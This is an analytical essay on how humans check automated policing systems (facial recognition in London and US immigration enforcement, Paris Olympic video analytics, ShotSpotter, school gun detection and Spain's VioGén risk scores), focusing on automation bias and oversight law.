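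Two other trials show how much the results depend on where the cameras are. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met ran fixed cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, in south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned, 173 arrests and one false alert in 24 operations. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison it is hard to say how much of that was due to the cameras. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations. Their system raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The two trials had similar rates of false alerts per face scanned. Almost all the alerts in Croydon were correct and the only one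 at the stations was wrong, but a single alert is too few to give a meaningful percentage.

### What the Court of Appeal said about the human check

British courts have twice considered live facial recognition in detail, and only the earlier case dealt with the human check. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The judges found the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

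On the equality duty, the police had argued that nobody was stopped because of the software alone, since two people, at least one of them a police officer, first had to agree that the faces matched. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, noting that people are also known to make mistakes in identification. More importantly, the force had never tried to find out, through its own tests or anybody else's, whether the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The court held that the police had a duty to check whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was.

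I think a simple calculation makes the court's reasoning more persuasive.

Suppose the software produces 50 false matches for one group and 10 for another of the same size, and officers reject half of each. This halves the number of wrongful stops, but the first group still has 25 and the second 5, so the ratio remains five to one. An officer comparing one pair of faces cannot see the disparity. Finding it requires counting errors across many cases, which is a different kind of human oversight from the check in the van.

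The Met has since had its NEC software tested by the National Physical Laboratory and says the study found no statistically significant bias, although others dispute that analysis. Having the software tested partly meets what the court asked for.

### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. According to Inforrm, the brother was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

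Brothers can look very alike, so it's hard to blame the software or an operator for confusing them. The conversation on the street should have settled the matter, and eventually it did. But Thompson had to show, under threat of arrest, that he wasn't the man in the picture, when the police had no reason to suspect him apart from his face. Chiswick says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. That is an important safeguard, but a count of arrests does not include what happened to Thompson.

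Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they accepted that live facial recognition can be lawful. They argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom to choose where to use it, why and against whom that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

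The judges held that the policy was clear enough because it limited why and where the police could deploy face recognition and whom they could put on the watchlist, and it required senior approval. They rejected the argument that "operational experience" was too vague a ground for naming a crime hotspot, since the phrase referred to the force's accumulated knowledge and not to one officer's hunch. They concluded that the new rules did not have the defects the Court of Appeal had found in Bridges.

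Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, who said the judgment confirmed that the force was right, and acting lawfully, to use the technology. It does confirm that the rules limit officers' discretion enough. But several other questions were never before the court:

- The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges didn't decide whether scanning millions of people is justified by the arrests it produces.
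- They made no claim under the equality duty, on which Bridges had won.
- The judges did not assess how well operators and officers catch false matches, and stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology.
- They declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon, which they regarded as speculation.

The court also considered only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped Thompson. It did not decide whether the earlier rules were good enough. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, according to Inforrm.

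### The regulators and the planned law

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has been auditing how police forces use facial recognition. In August 2026 it published the results for five forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The recommendations included clearer senior oversight, better training and checks that the systems were accurate and fair.

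The ICO's findings on the Met followed in November. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO rated the force "reasonable" for both live and retrospective facial recognition. It made 11 recommendations about live use and 18 about retrospective searches, including all three that it called urgent. For live use, it found that the Met did not refresh its officers' training or officially record who had completed it. The Met defends the technology mainly by saying that a trained person checks every match, so it should be able to show that the person has been trained.

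A "reasonable" rating means that suitable procedures for protecting personal data exist but need improvement. It does not measure how many false matches officers catch.

Essex Police provides an example of oversight of the whole system. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the force paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The last deployment before the audit, on 26 August 2025, was the force's 77th, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. An officer looking at a single alert could not have made the decision to pause, because it required reviewing the results as a whole and having the authority to switch the cameras off.

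William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises the government on these technologies. In *Home Office Consultation*, his response to the government's plans for a new law, he accepts the usual formula of a "human in the loop" but warns that the person may come to rely on the software without questioning it. He argues that the law must guard against policing becoming "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". He wants it to state that officers keep real oversight and are accountable for how they use the technology. The public also seems to want human oversight. In a 2025 survey for the ICO, 81% of respondents agreed that police officers should manually review matches.

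The government announced plans for a new law and an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* adds that the watchdog will be able to pause deployments, and that forces will have to produce evidence from independent tests that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race. The testing requirement would make the central point of Bridges a general rule. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has said that the Police Reform Bill will contain the framework.

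Much of the detail is still missing. Webster welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which would be left to a code of practice, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer little legal accountability when police break them, and wants the government to halt the expansion of live facial recognition until the safeguards are in place. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) also notes that codes of practice aren't usually enforceable in themselves. The ICO supports a more specific law, as long as it builds on data protection law instead of replacing it.

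That seems right to me, and it matters most for the human check. A code telling officers to compare faces carefully would change little, but a duty to publish how many false matches operators rejected, and how many innocent people officers went on to stop, would at least let outsiders see whether the check works.

### When the officer chooses whom to scan

With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone, and an app searches for the face in a database. South Wales Police has piloted such an app, and the Met was developing its own when the ICO carried out its audit. Because the officer photographs only one person, the method avoids the mass scanning that critics of live facial recognition object to. But the officer chooses that person before the software runs, perhaps for a poor reason, whereas a live camera scans everyone first and leaves the officer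 to decide about a few.

US immigration officers use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Citing leaked emails, the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using it. An officer points a phone at a person's face, and the app compares the picture with government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers. It can return a name, a date of birth and information about immigration status. 404 Media later reported that the app could search about 200 million images. That is roughly ten thousand times as many as on a Met watchlist, which makes false matches more likely.

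In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the US House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had said they treated an apparent match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner.

This is a political opponent's report of a private briefing, not a published rule. If it is accurate, it reverses the idea of human review. A birth certificate is the kind of independent evidence that investigators in England are supposed to look for after a match. An officer who may disregard it has no good way to discover that the app is wrong, so the scan comes close to substitutive automation, even though a person holds the phone and makes the arrest.

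A 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, prohibited law enforcement action based solely on a facial recognition match. The directive disappeared from the department's website in 2025, and it was unclear whether it still applied.

A case in Oregon shows how an officer may handle a doubtful result. In early 2026, WIRED reported an immigration agent's testimony about scanning the face of a handcuffed woman. She was looking down, so the agent moved her to get a picture, and she cried out in pain. The app suggested a woman called Maria, a match the agent considered a "maybe". Agents called out the name to see if the handcuffed woman would react. She didn't, so they took another photograph, and the app returned a different identity, which the agent was also unsure about.

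At least one of the two results must have been wrong. Calling out the name was a crude check, but it did not depend on the woman's face, and her failure to answer was evidence against the match. Yet when asked in court what had justified the arrest, the agent cited a possible facial recognition match, her speaking Spanish, and her being with other people who seemed to be foreigners. The agent also testified that the app showed no confidence level. The agent had two pictures to compare but, unlike the officer in London's control van, no similarity score or fixed threshold.

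The department defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that helps officers establish identity and immigration status accurately. It says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration data, and that privacy rules govern its use. A high threshold would reduce false matches, as it does in London. But the department has not published figures like the Met's, with scans, matches and errors for each operation, so outsiders can't check the claim. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people may not refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

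Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over its immigration operations there, including its use of the app. They say officers had by then used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. Democrats in Congress have proposed restrictions. A bill from Bennie Thompson would confine the app largely to official border crossings, and a Senate bill of February 2026 would ban immigration agencies from using facial recognition.

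The UK government also plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", including to find people who are in the country without papers, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The Met uses its cameras to look for people whom the police or the courts have already named. If officers use them to look for people whose right to be in the country is in doubt, they will need to confirm each person's immigration status as well as their identity, because immigration records can be wrong or out of date even when the face match is right.

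## Sensors and cameras that raise alerts by themselves

Some systems watch or listen all the time and raise an alert whenever the software finds something, unlike a phone app, which an officer uses to scan a chosen person. London's live cameras work this way, and their alerts go first to an operator in a van. Elsewhere, the first person to see an alert may be a railway employee in a control room, a reviewer at the company that sells the system, a head teacher or a patrol officer. Some can see a live picture of the scene, while others have only a recording of a bang. How long they have to decide depends mostly on how soon someone must arrive for the alert to be useful.

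### Video analysis at the Paris Olympics

The French state railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them. A law of 19 May 2023, written for the 2024 Olympics, let SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the police try out software that analyses live footage and shows staff which camera to look at. They could use it only to protect sports, cultural and recreational events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree limited the software to detecting eight situations: an abandoned object, a weapon, a fire, a person on the ground after a fall, someone in a forbidden area, someone going the wrong way, a sudden crowd movement and overcrowding.

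The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification. An alert could only draw attention to a situation. Nobody could base a prosecution or a decision about an individual on the alert alone, and staff had to keep the software under their control at all times. In June 2024, France's human rights commission warned that automation bias could lead operators to carry out the software's suggestions instead of checking them.

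Each organisation arranged this control differently, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the trial. At SNCF, alerts went to the ordinary video operators, who could call up any of the 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region to see more of the scene. RATP sent its alerts to a separate room, where staff looked at neighbouring cameras, checked doubtful cases in pairs and contacted the security control room if they thought something was wrong. The control room then decided whether to send a team, so two groups of people had to review an alert before it could affect a passenger.

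The alert identified the camera and the type of situation, but did not mark the part of the picture that triggered it. RATP would have liked such a mark, but SNCF didn't want one because it preferred its staff to judge the picture without influence from the software. A mark would make each check quicker, but an operator who has to find the problem unaided is probably less likely to approve an alert just because the software raised it.

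The results varied widely between situations:

| Situation | Organisation and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
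| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 |

Each organisation counted errors in its own way, so small differences between their error counts mean little. Crowd movements produced few alerts, partly because staff had set the software to react only to very fast ones. The Paris police tested the detection of fallen people but did not use it live, because the software confused fallen people with objects of a similar size. Only the city of Cannes, which used another company's product, looked for weapons. At its film festival, an outstretched arm or somebody scratching their nose could set off the alert.

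The software reported benches, cleaning equipment and puddles as abandoned objects, and sometimes people who were sitting still, including homeless people. An operator can see at a glance that a puddle isn't a suitcase, so this check is much easier than deciding whether two similar faces belong to the same man. But it still takes time, and most of the correct alerts weren't useful either. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's software correctly reported as unattended during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment. RATP's staff passed on 14 of their 1,569 correct alerts to the control room.

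At the Cannes festival, the software raised more alerts than the police could check. It produced 37,194 in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds, and only one municipal police officer was on duty in each shift to handle them. The officers processed 25,639, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. Almost a third were left unprocessed and so did not get the human control that the law required. At later events, the city chose better-placed cameras and set a higher threshold for alerts, and the officers found the work manageable. One weapon alert took them to a funfair, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won as a prize.

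The trial produced much less evidence about what the software missed. The committee wanted staff to test the software by abandoning bags and entering forbidden areas, but the organisations rarely did so. SNCF did compare the alerts with its incident reports and found no missed events on the cameras concerned.

The software was most useful where few people were around. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue, the police used it to watch a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols. They could send a drone to check an alert and officers on bicycles to respond. One intruder they dealt with would probably have gone unnoticed without the software. SNCF credits the software with three interventions during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas, and RATP halved the time its teams took to respond after an alert. These are modest results for about €880,000, but the Games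 were an unfavourable test because Paris was full of police officers, soldiers and volunteers who could see most incidents themselves.

SNCF also left the software off in stations where nobody could have reached a person on the tracks in time, even if an attentive operator had confirmed a correct alert.

In one case, an SNCF operator received an alert about a person in a closed tunnel, confirmed it on live video and sent a security team, which reported the person for an offence. The official record names the operator but doesn't mention the software, on the grounds that a human had established the offence. This is consistent with the law, but anyone reading the record can't tell that an algorithm first flagged the person.

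### From an Olympic trial to permanent sites

The French trial was supposed to end in March 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, the Constitutional Council rejected one attempt to extend it that April because legislators had put the extension in an unrelated transport security bill. Public Sénat's *JO 2030 : La loi olympique définitivement adoptée par le Parlement* reports that Parliament then reopened the trial until December 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The RIPOST law of 18 August 2026, a wider law on public order, extended it to the end of 2030.

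The new law also allows the software at public buildings and other places that face a particular threat, even when no event is taking place. Each authorisation lasts up to three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat persists. The transport minister has named airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's main station as possible sites (Başhoruz, *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, 2026). The interior ministry has to draw up the list of sites, and lawyers were still waiting for it in early October (Clubic, *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*, 2026).

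La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) objects that renewable authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent while the government still calls it an experiment. In Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, the socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie lists the situations in which the software performed badly and accuses the government of making it permanent by stealth. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, calls the software indispensable and says it only helps people who have to watch many screens.

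An earlier inquiry by the Sénat found the results too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. A longer trial makes sense on that evidence, particularly as staff got better results when they had weeks to adjust the cameras. It will only settle whether to keep the software if the organisations also test what the software misses, which was mostly not done in the first trial.

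### Face matches on officers' phones in New Orleans

In New Orleans, a face match could reach a patrol officer without passing through a control room. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has more than 200 facial recognition cameras on homes and businesses in the city. According to Bolts, it places the cameras, keeps the database of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on a university campus. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that when the software found a possible match, an app automatically sent officers the person's name and current location.

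In New Orleans, a private organisation kept the watchlist and its software alerted officers, so the officer who received an alert was the first person in the police to see it. The officer could compare the faces and ask for identification on the street, but had to get there before the person moved on. London's police draw up their own watchlist and have an operator who can reject a bad match before officers respond.

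A 2022 city ordinance, however, limited facial recognition to searches in specific cases of violent crime, according to Agaro (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. Biometric Update reports that the police could use it only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval. Officers were supposed to send a picture to a state intelligence centre, where more than one trained examiner had to agree on a match. This review takes time and starts with a picture from a crime that has already happened. A live alert is useful for only a few minutes, so the police could not have followed the ordinance and kept the alerts as they were.

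The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the Washington Post was investigating them. By then, officers had been using information from the network for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). Kirkpatrick told Michigan Public (2025) that she had concluded before the story came out that the arrangement might violate the ordinance. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana says the arrangement plainly violated it.

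The city council then considered changing the law to permit live facial recognition by the police and their partners, with new rules on reporting and oversight. It postponed its decision in September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025), and the proposal stalled amid public criticism. In December 2025, Project NOLA restored police access to its network, but the live alerts remained suspended, according to Biometric Update.

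Supporters of the network can point to some successes. The Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local non-profit, says the network's footage helped police track the man who drove into a crowd in the French Quarter on 1 January 2025 and establish that he had acted alone. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, Project NOLA's software found two of them in the French Quarter within minutes, and police soon caught both. Lagarde argues that pausing the system causes delays and sometimes deaths.

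However, the automatic alerts were already off when the men escaped. Reason reports that Kirkpatrick considered this use of facial recognition well within the ordinance. The two arrests are good evidence that the cameras can find fugitives, but they also suggest that the police can benefit from the cameras without software sending unchecked matches to every officer's phone.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

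ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street furniture to detect gunfire. When several sensors pick up a bang, the software works out where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. It then labels the sound as a gunshot, a firework or something else. An employee of the company listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and confirms or changes the label, normally within about a minute. If the employee decides it was a gunshot, the police receive an alert with a location.

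The reviewer hears the sound but cannot see the street, and the officers arrive after the noise has stopped, so neither can easily tell whether the other was right.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts in Chicago between January 2020 and May 2021 that ShotSpotter had confirmed as probable gunshots. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of these cases, or 9.1%. Fox News (2021) gives the total as 41,830 dispatches, which would make the share 10.9%, but the published 9.1% matches the larger total. About 2% of alerts (1,056) appeared to lead directly to officers stopping someone, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*.

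Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) compares the company's claim of 97% accuracy with the inspector general's findings. The two numbers measure different things. A shooter can drive away before the police arrive, and officers may not find a cartridge case in the dark, so the other 91% of alerts were certainly not all false. But the company's figure depends on customers reporting mistakes. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the noise was a gunshot or a firework, so they have no mistake to report. The true accuracy could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, and the reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

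Alerts can also affect people who were nowhere near the sound. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that the technology had changed how officers behave. Some cited the frequency of alerts in an area as one reason for stopping or searching a person there. The EFF (2021), a digital rights group, regards such stops as illegal. A reviewer who confirms a doubtful alert may therefore add to suspicion of the whole neighbourhood.

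Chicago's police defended the city's gunshot sensors, saying the system had detected hundreds of shootings that nobody would otherwise have reported. This is a serious argument, because residents often don't call the police about gunfire, and officers who arrive quickly may find a wounded person. The inspector general's figures didn't measure that benefit. The city still ended its contract and switched the sensors off in September 2024.

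The reviewers' power to change a label became an issue in the prosecution of Michael Williams. Chicago police arrested Williams in 2020 over the death of Safarian Herring, a young man who was shot in Williams's car on the night of 31 May. Williams said the shot came from another car. The prosecution relied on a silent video of Williams's car and on evidence from ShotSpotter. The software had first labelled the sound a firework, and a reviewer had changed the label to gunshot. The defence also argued that an analyst had later moved the sound's location close to where a camera had filmed the car.

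The company replied that correcting the software's label is an ordinary part of the reviewers' job and denied that anyone had moved the location. It said that the first alert and the later report gave the same coordinates, and that the location only seemed to change because of the street address the system had assigned to a large park. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence before a judge ruled on its reliability. In July 2021, after Williams had spent almost a year in jail, the judge dismissed the case at their request because there wasn't enough evidence.

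The reviewer's decision wasn't suspicious in itself, since reviewers who could only dismiss alerts would be no help when the software mistakes gunfire for fireworks. But this override helped to build a case against a man, whereas the overrides in Paris mostly dismissed false alarms. A jury would have needed to know what the reviewer had heard in the recording and how often such corrections are right, and it couldn't have learned either from an overall accuracy figure.

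### A cancelled alert at a school in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert's gun-detection software. The software raised an alert about Allen, who had been eating crisps and had an empty packet.

Statements from the school, the police and the company largely agree on what happened next:

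1. Omnilert says its own reviewers looked at the picture, thought it showed a gun and passed it to the school system's safety team within seconds.
2. The principal's letter to families says the safety team quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.
3. The principal, who had received the alert but had not realised that the team had cancelled it, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
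4. That officer asked the local police station for support.
5. Armed officers arrived, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found no weapon. Allen says they pointed guns at him and made him kneel.

The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time. The superintendent of schools said the software had raised an alert, as it was supposed to, so that people could decide whether there was cause for concern. Omnilert also said its system had worked as designed.

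The safety team, reviewing the alert second, corrected the first reviewers' mistake, as a two-stage check should. But a correct human review protects people only if it reaches those who act on the alert, and the officers who handcuffed Allen were acting on the original one. By Allen's account, the officers arrived about 20 minutes after he had finished eating, so there seems to have been time to tell them about the correction.

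At RATP, the alert went no further unless a reviewer contacted the control room, so nobody would approach the passenger if that message failed. At Kenwood, the principal already had the alert, and armed police came when the cancellation failed to get through. RATP's arrangement is safer for innocent people, but it would be dangerous if a reviewer missed a real gunman or took too long to respond. A school has a good reason to warn its principal immediately, because a shooting can be over within minutes.

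It is unclear how much such software helps in a real shooting. In January 2025, a pupil shot and killed another pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and Omnilert's software did not detect the gun. The school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for them to get a clear view of it. This is only one case, and early detection could still save lives elsewhere. A school can keep that possible benefit by sending the first alert to the principal, as long as everyone who gets the alert also gets any cancellation and checks with the safety team before calling for armed officers, or at least while the officers are on their way.

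## Risk scores for victims and suspects

An alert about a gun or an intruder is about something happening now, so a second look at the picture can often show whether it is right. A risk score is a forecast, such as how likely a man is to attack his partner again, and the officer reviewing it must decide whether to trust it before the outcome is known. If the police then protect the woman well, the attack may never happen, and it remains unclear whether the score was right.

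Spain has the best-known system of this kind, VioGén. Police have used it since 2007 to assess women who have suffered violence from a current or former partner. It had 106,972 active cases on 30 September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026).

### From a questionnaire to police protection

An officer, never the victim, fills in a form about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances. Its topics include weapons, death threats and extreme jealousy. According to Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, the software adds a fixed number of points for each risk factor, and the total determines the risk level. In an earlier version of the form, medium risk began at 21.9 points and extreme risk at 45.3.

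The developers chose these cut-offs so that few women in danger would score too low and most serious cases would rank above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available for protecting them. The cut-offs are fixed and there is no quota, so Eticas goes too far when it concludes elsewhere that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow. But officers who see a "low" score should know that staffing influenced the cut-off for that level.

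The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry's protocol. The officer must try to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and must complete an assessment before she leaves the police station. The software then assigns one of four levels:

| Level | Next review if nothing happens | Examples of protection |
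|---|---|---|
| Low | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Periodic contact; police ask the man to hand in any licensed guns |
| Medium | Within 30 days | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | Within 7 days | Frequent checks on the man's movements; police ask prosecutors for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | Within 72 hours | Permanent police protection; intensive monitoring of the man |

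The officer can raise the level if there are signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but can't lower it. So officers can correct false negatives but not false positives. This makes sense when a missed danger can lead to a death, although an unnecessary "extreme" rating takes officers away from other women. Police may also close a low-risk case later if no court measures are in force and the officer sees no conditions that could lead to another attack.

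### Where the 5% figure comes from

Officers reportedly keep the software's score in 95% of cases and raise it in 5%. Eticas takes the figure from Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a study from that year. The figure is a share of cases, but Eticas at one point reports it as 95% of officers, which would mean that most officers never change a score.

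The figure is also old. Police were using version 3.1 of the form in 2014, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an Interior Ministry book on how the forms developed. The ministry has since introduced two more versions and a new protocol. A newspaper investigation reposted by the AI Incident Database found that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

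Some officers may well defer to the machine, but the 5% rate can't show it, because they would also have little to correct if the score were accurate. Many critics nevertheless treat the rate as proof of deference. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), for example, describes officers who trusted the score despite warning signs and calls this automation bias.

If officers raise the risk level in 50 of 1,000 cases, and are right each time, the override rate is 5% however many women the software scored too low. The officers would have caught every mistake if it had scored 50 women too low, but missed 150 women in danger if it had scored 200 too low.

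The rate may also leave out some human judgement. Officers can fill in the form again for up to 72 hours before it becomes final, and they have to decide what counts as extreme jealousy, for example. An officer who is worried about a woman could raise her score through the answers without formally overriding it.

### Women who had scored low

The two explanations imply different levels of accuracy for the score. If it is highly accurate, 5% may be about right. A 2017 study by VioGén's developers, which AlgorithmWatch discusses, found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack above one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. At 0.658 the system gets the order wrong about one time in three, and at 0.8 one time in five. A score this accurate is useful, but there are still many errors for an attentive officer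 to correct.

The killings are more troubling. In 2014 the newspaper El Mundo published a leaked document about 15 women killed that year after reporting their attackers. Fourteen had been rated at low risk or at the level below it, then called "no apreciado", which meant the police had detected no particular risk. But most women in the system were at those two levels. Eticas' figures for 2015, the earliest it gives, put 94% of active cases there. If the score were unrelated to the risk of being killed, we would expect about 14 of the 15 to be at those levels.

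So the score seems to have been little help in predicting which women would be killed. Fifteen cases are very few, though, and protection may have saved some of the women with higher scores. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the start, argues that the system should be judged on how well it predicts new assaults, because killings are too rare to predict. The developers estimate that about one in 10,000 women who report are later killed. In 2019 the ministry added a separate calculation of the risk of a lethal attack, which can automatically raise the risk level.

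A low score can also influence people outside the police. In February 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, reported her husband for threats. She had recorded him saying that they would all end up dead. The police assessed the risk as low, and a judge cited that assessment as one reason for refusing to stop the father's visits. Seven months later he killed their two daughters, aged two and six. The case doesn't prove automation bias, because it isn't known why the officer left the score unchanged. But the judge used a score meant for allocating police protection in a decision about children, whose risk the form did not yet assess separately.

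Eticas couldn't get the ministry's data to measure such failures, so it used court records of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after a report. It counted a case as a false negative if no police protection had followed. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' summary of the findings, reports that 71 women were killed after a complaint that had not led to a risk level with protection. It gives the period as 2003 to 2021, which starts four years before VioGén existed. A sample of only women who were killed also can't show how many low scores were right.

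Over 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, which many had to answer in a state of shock, and only 35% had learned their score. Eticas also found that the form gave too little weight to psychological violence. An officer who accepts the score may therefore be relying on unreliable answers as well as a flawed formula.

Many killings happen without an earlier report that could have led to a risk score. According to AIthropology Lab, men killed 47 current or former partners in 2026 up to 23 November, and in 34 of those cases there was no earlier report. Eight of the other 13 women had a restraining order in force, which the killer broke.

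### The 2025 redesign

The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025, along with a new platform, VioGén-2. It abolished the "no apreciado" level, which had covered 45% of active cases in 2021. The ministry conceded that the name did not match reality, since some women rated at that level were later seriously attacked. Everyone in the system is now rated at least low risk. Relabelling these cases makes the result less falsely reassuring but doesn't improve the forecast.

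Under the protocol, the officer also supervises the result, makes the final decision, and must tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. The protocol rules out machine learning, so the system doesn't adjust its own criteria or cut-offs. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) had used VioGén's records to argue for an algorithm that learns from past cases. A university team is now testing whether such techniques would help, but its director told El Español that the ministry won't let an algorithm decide alone (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026).

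In January 2026 a 33-year-old woman was killed in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports that police had rated her risk as low. Officials were already planning to add attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill the children to VioGén's risk factors, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). The revision was still unfinished in December, and the next government will have to introduce it (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

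### What data would reveal automation bias

It is hard to judge the scores that officers left unchanged by what later happened to the women, because police protection affects those outcomes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that police interventions usually don't appear in the data, so a dangerous case that the police made safe looks as if it had been low-risk all along. The ministry also cannot withhold protection from a control group to see what would have happened without it.

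A better test would have specialists rate the risk in a random sample of case files without seeing the software's scores. If they rated the risk higher than the software did in about 5% of cases, and mostly in the same cases where officers raised the level, the low override rate would be no cause for concern. If they rated it higher in 20%, officers would be missing many cases that need a higher level. The test wouldn't show why. Some officers may trust the software too much, while others may see the danger but know that their station has nobody to send.

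To tell these apart, the police could ask officers to record their own estimate before the software shows its result. Officers who often start with "high" and then accept "low" could be asked why they accepted the lower score. Workload would be another clue. Eticas cites a 2020 study that found officers relied more on the automatic score as the pandemic increased their work. If the cases had not changed, the heavier workload can't have made the score more accurate.

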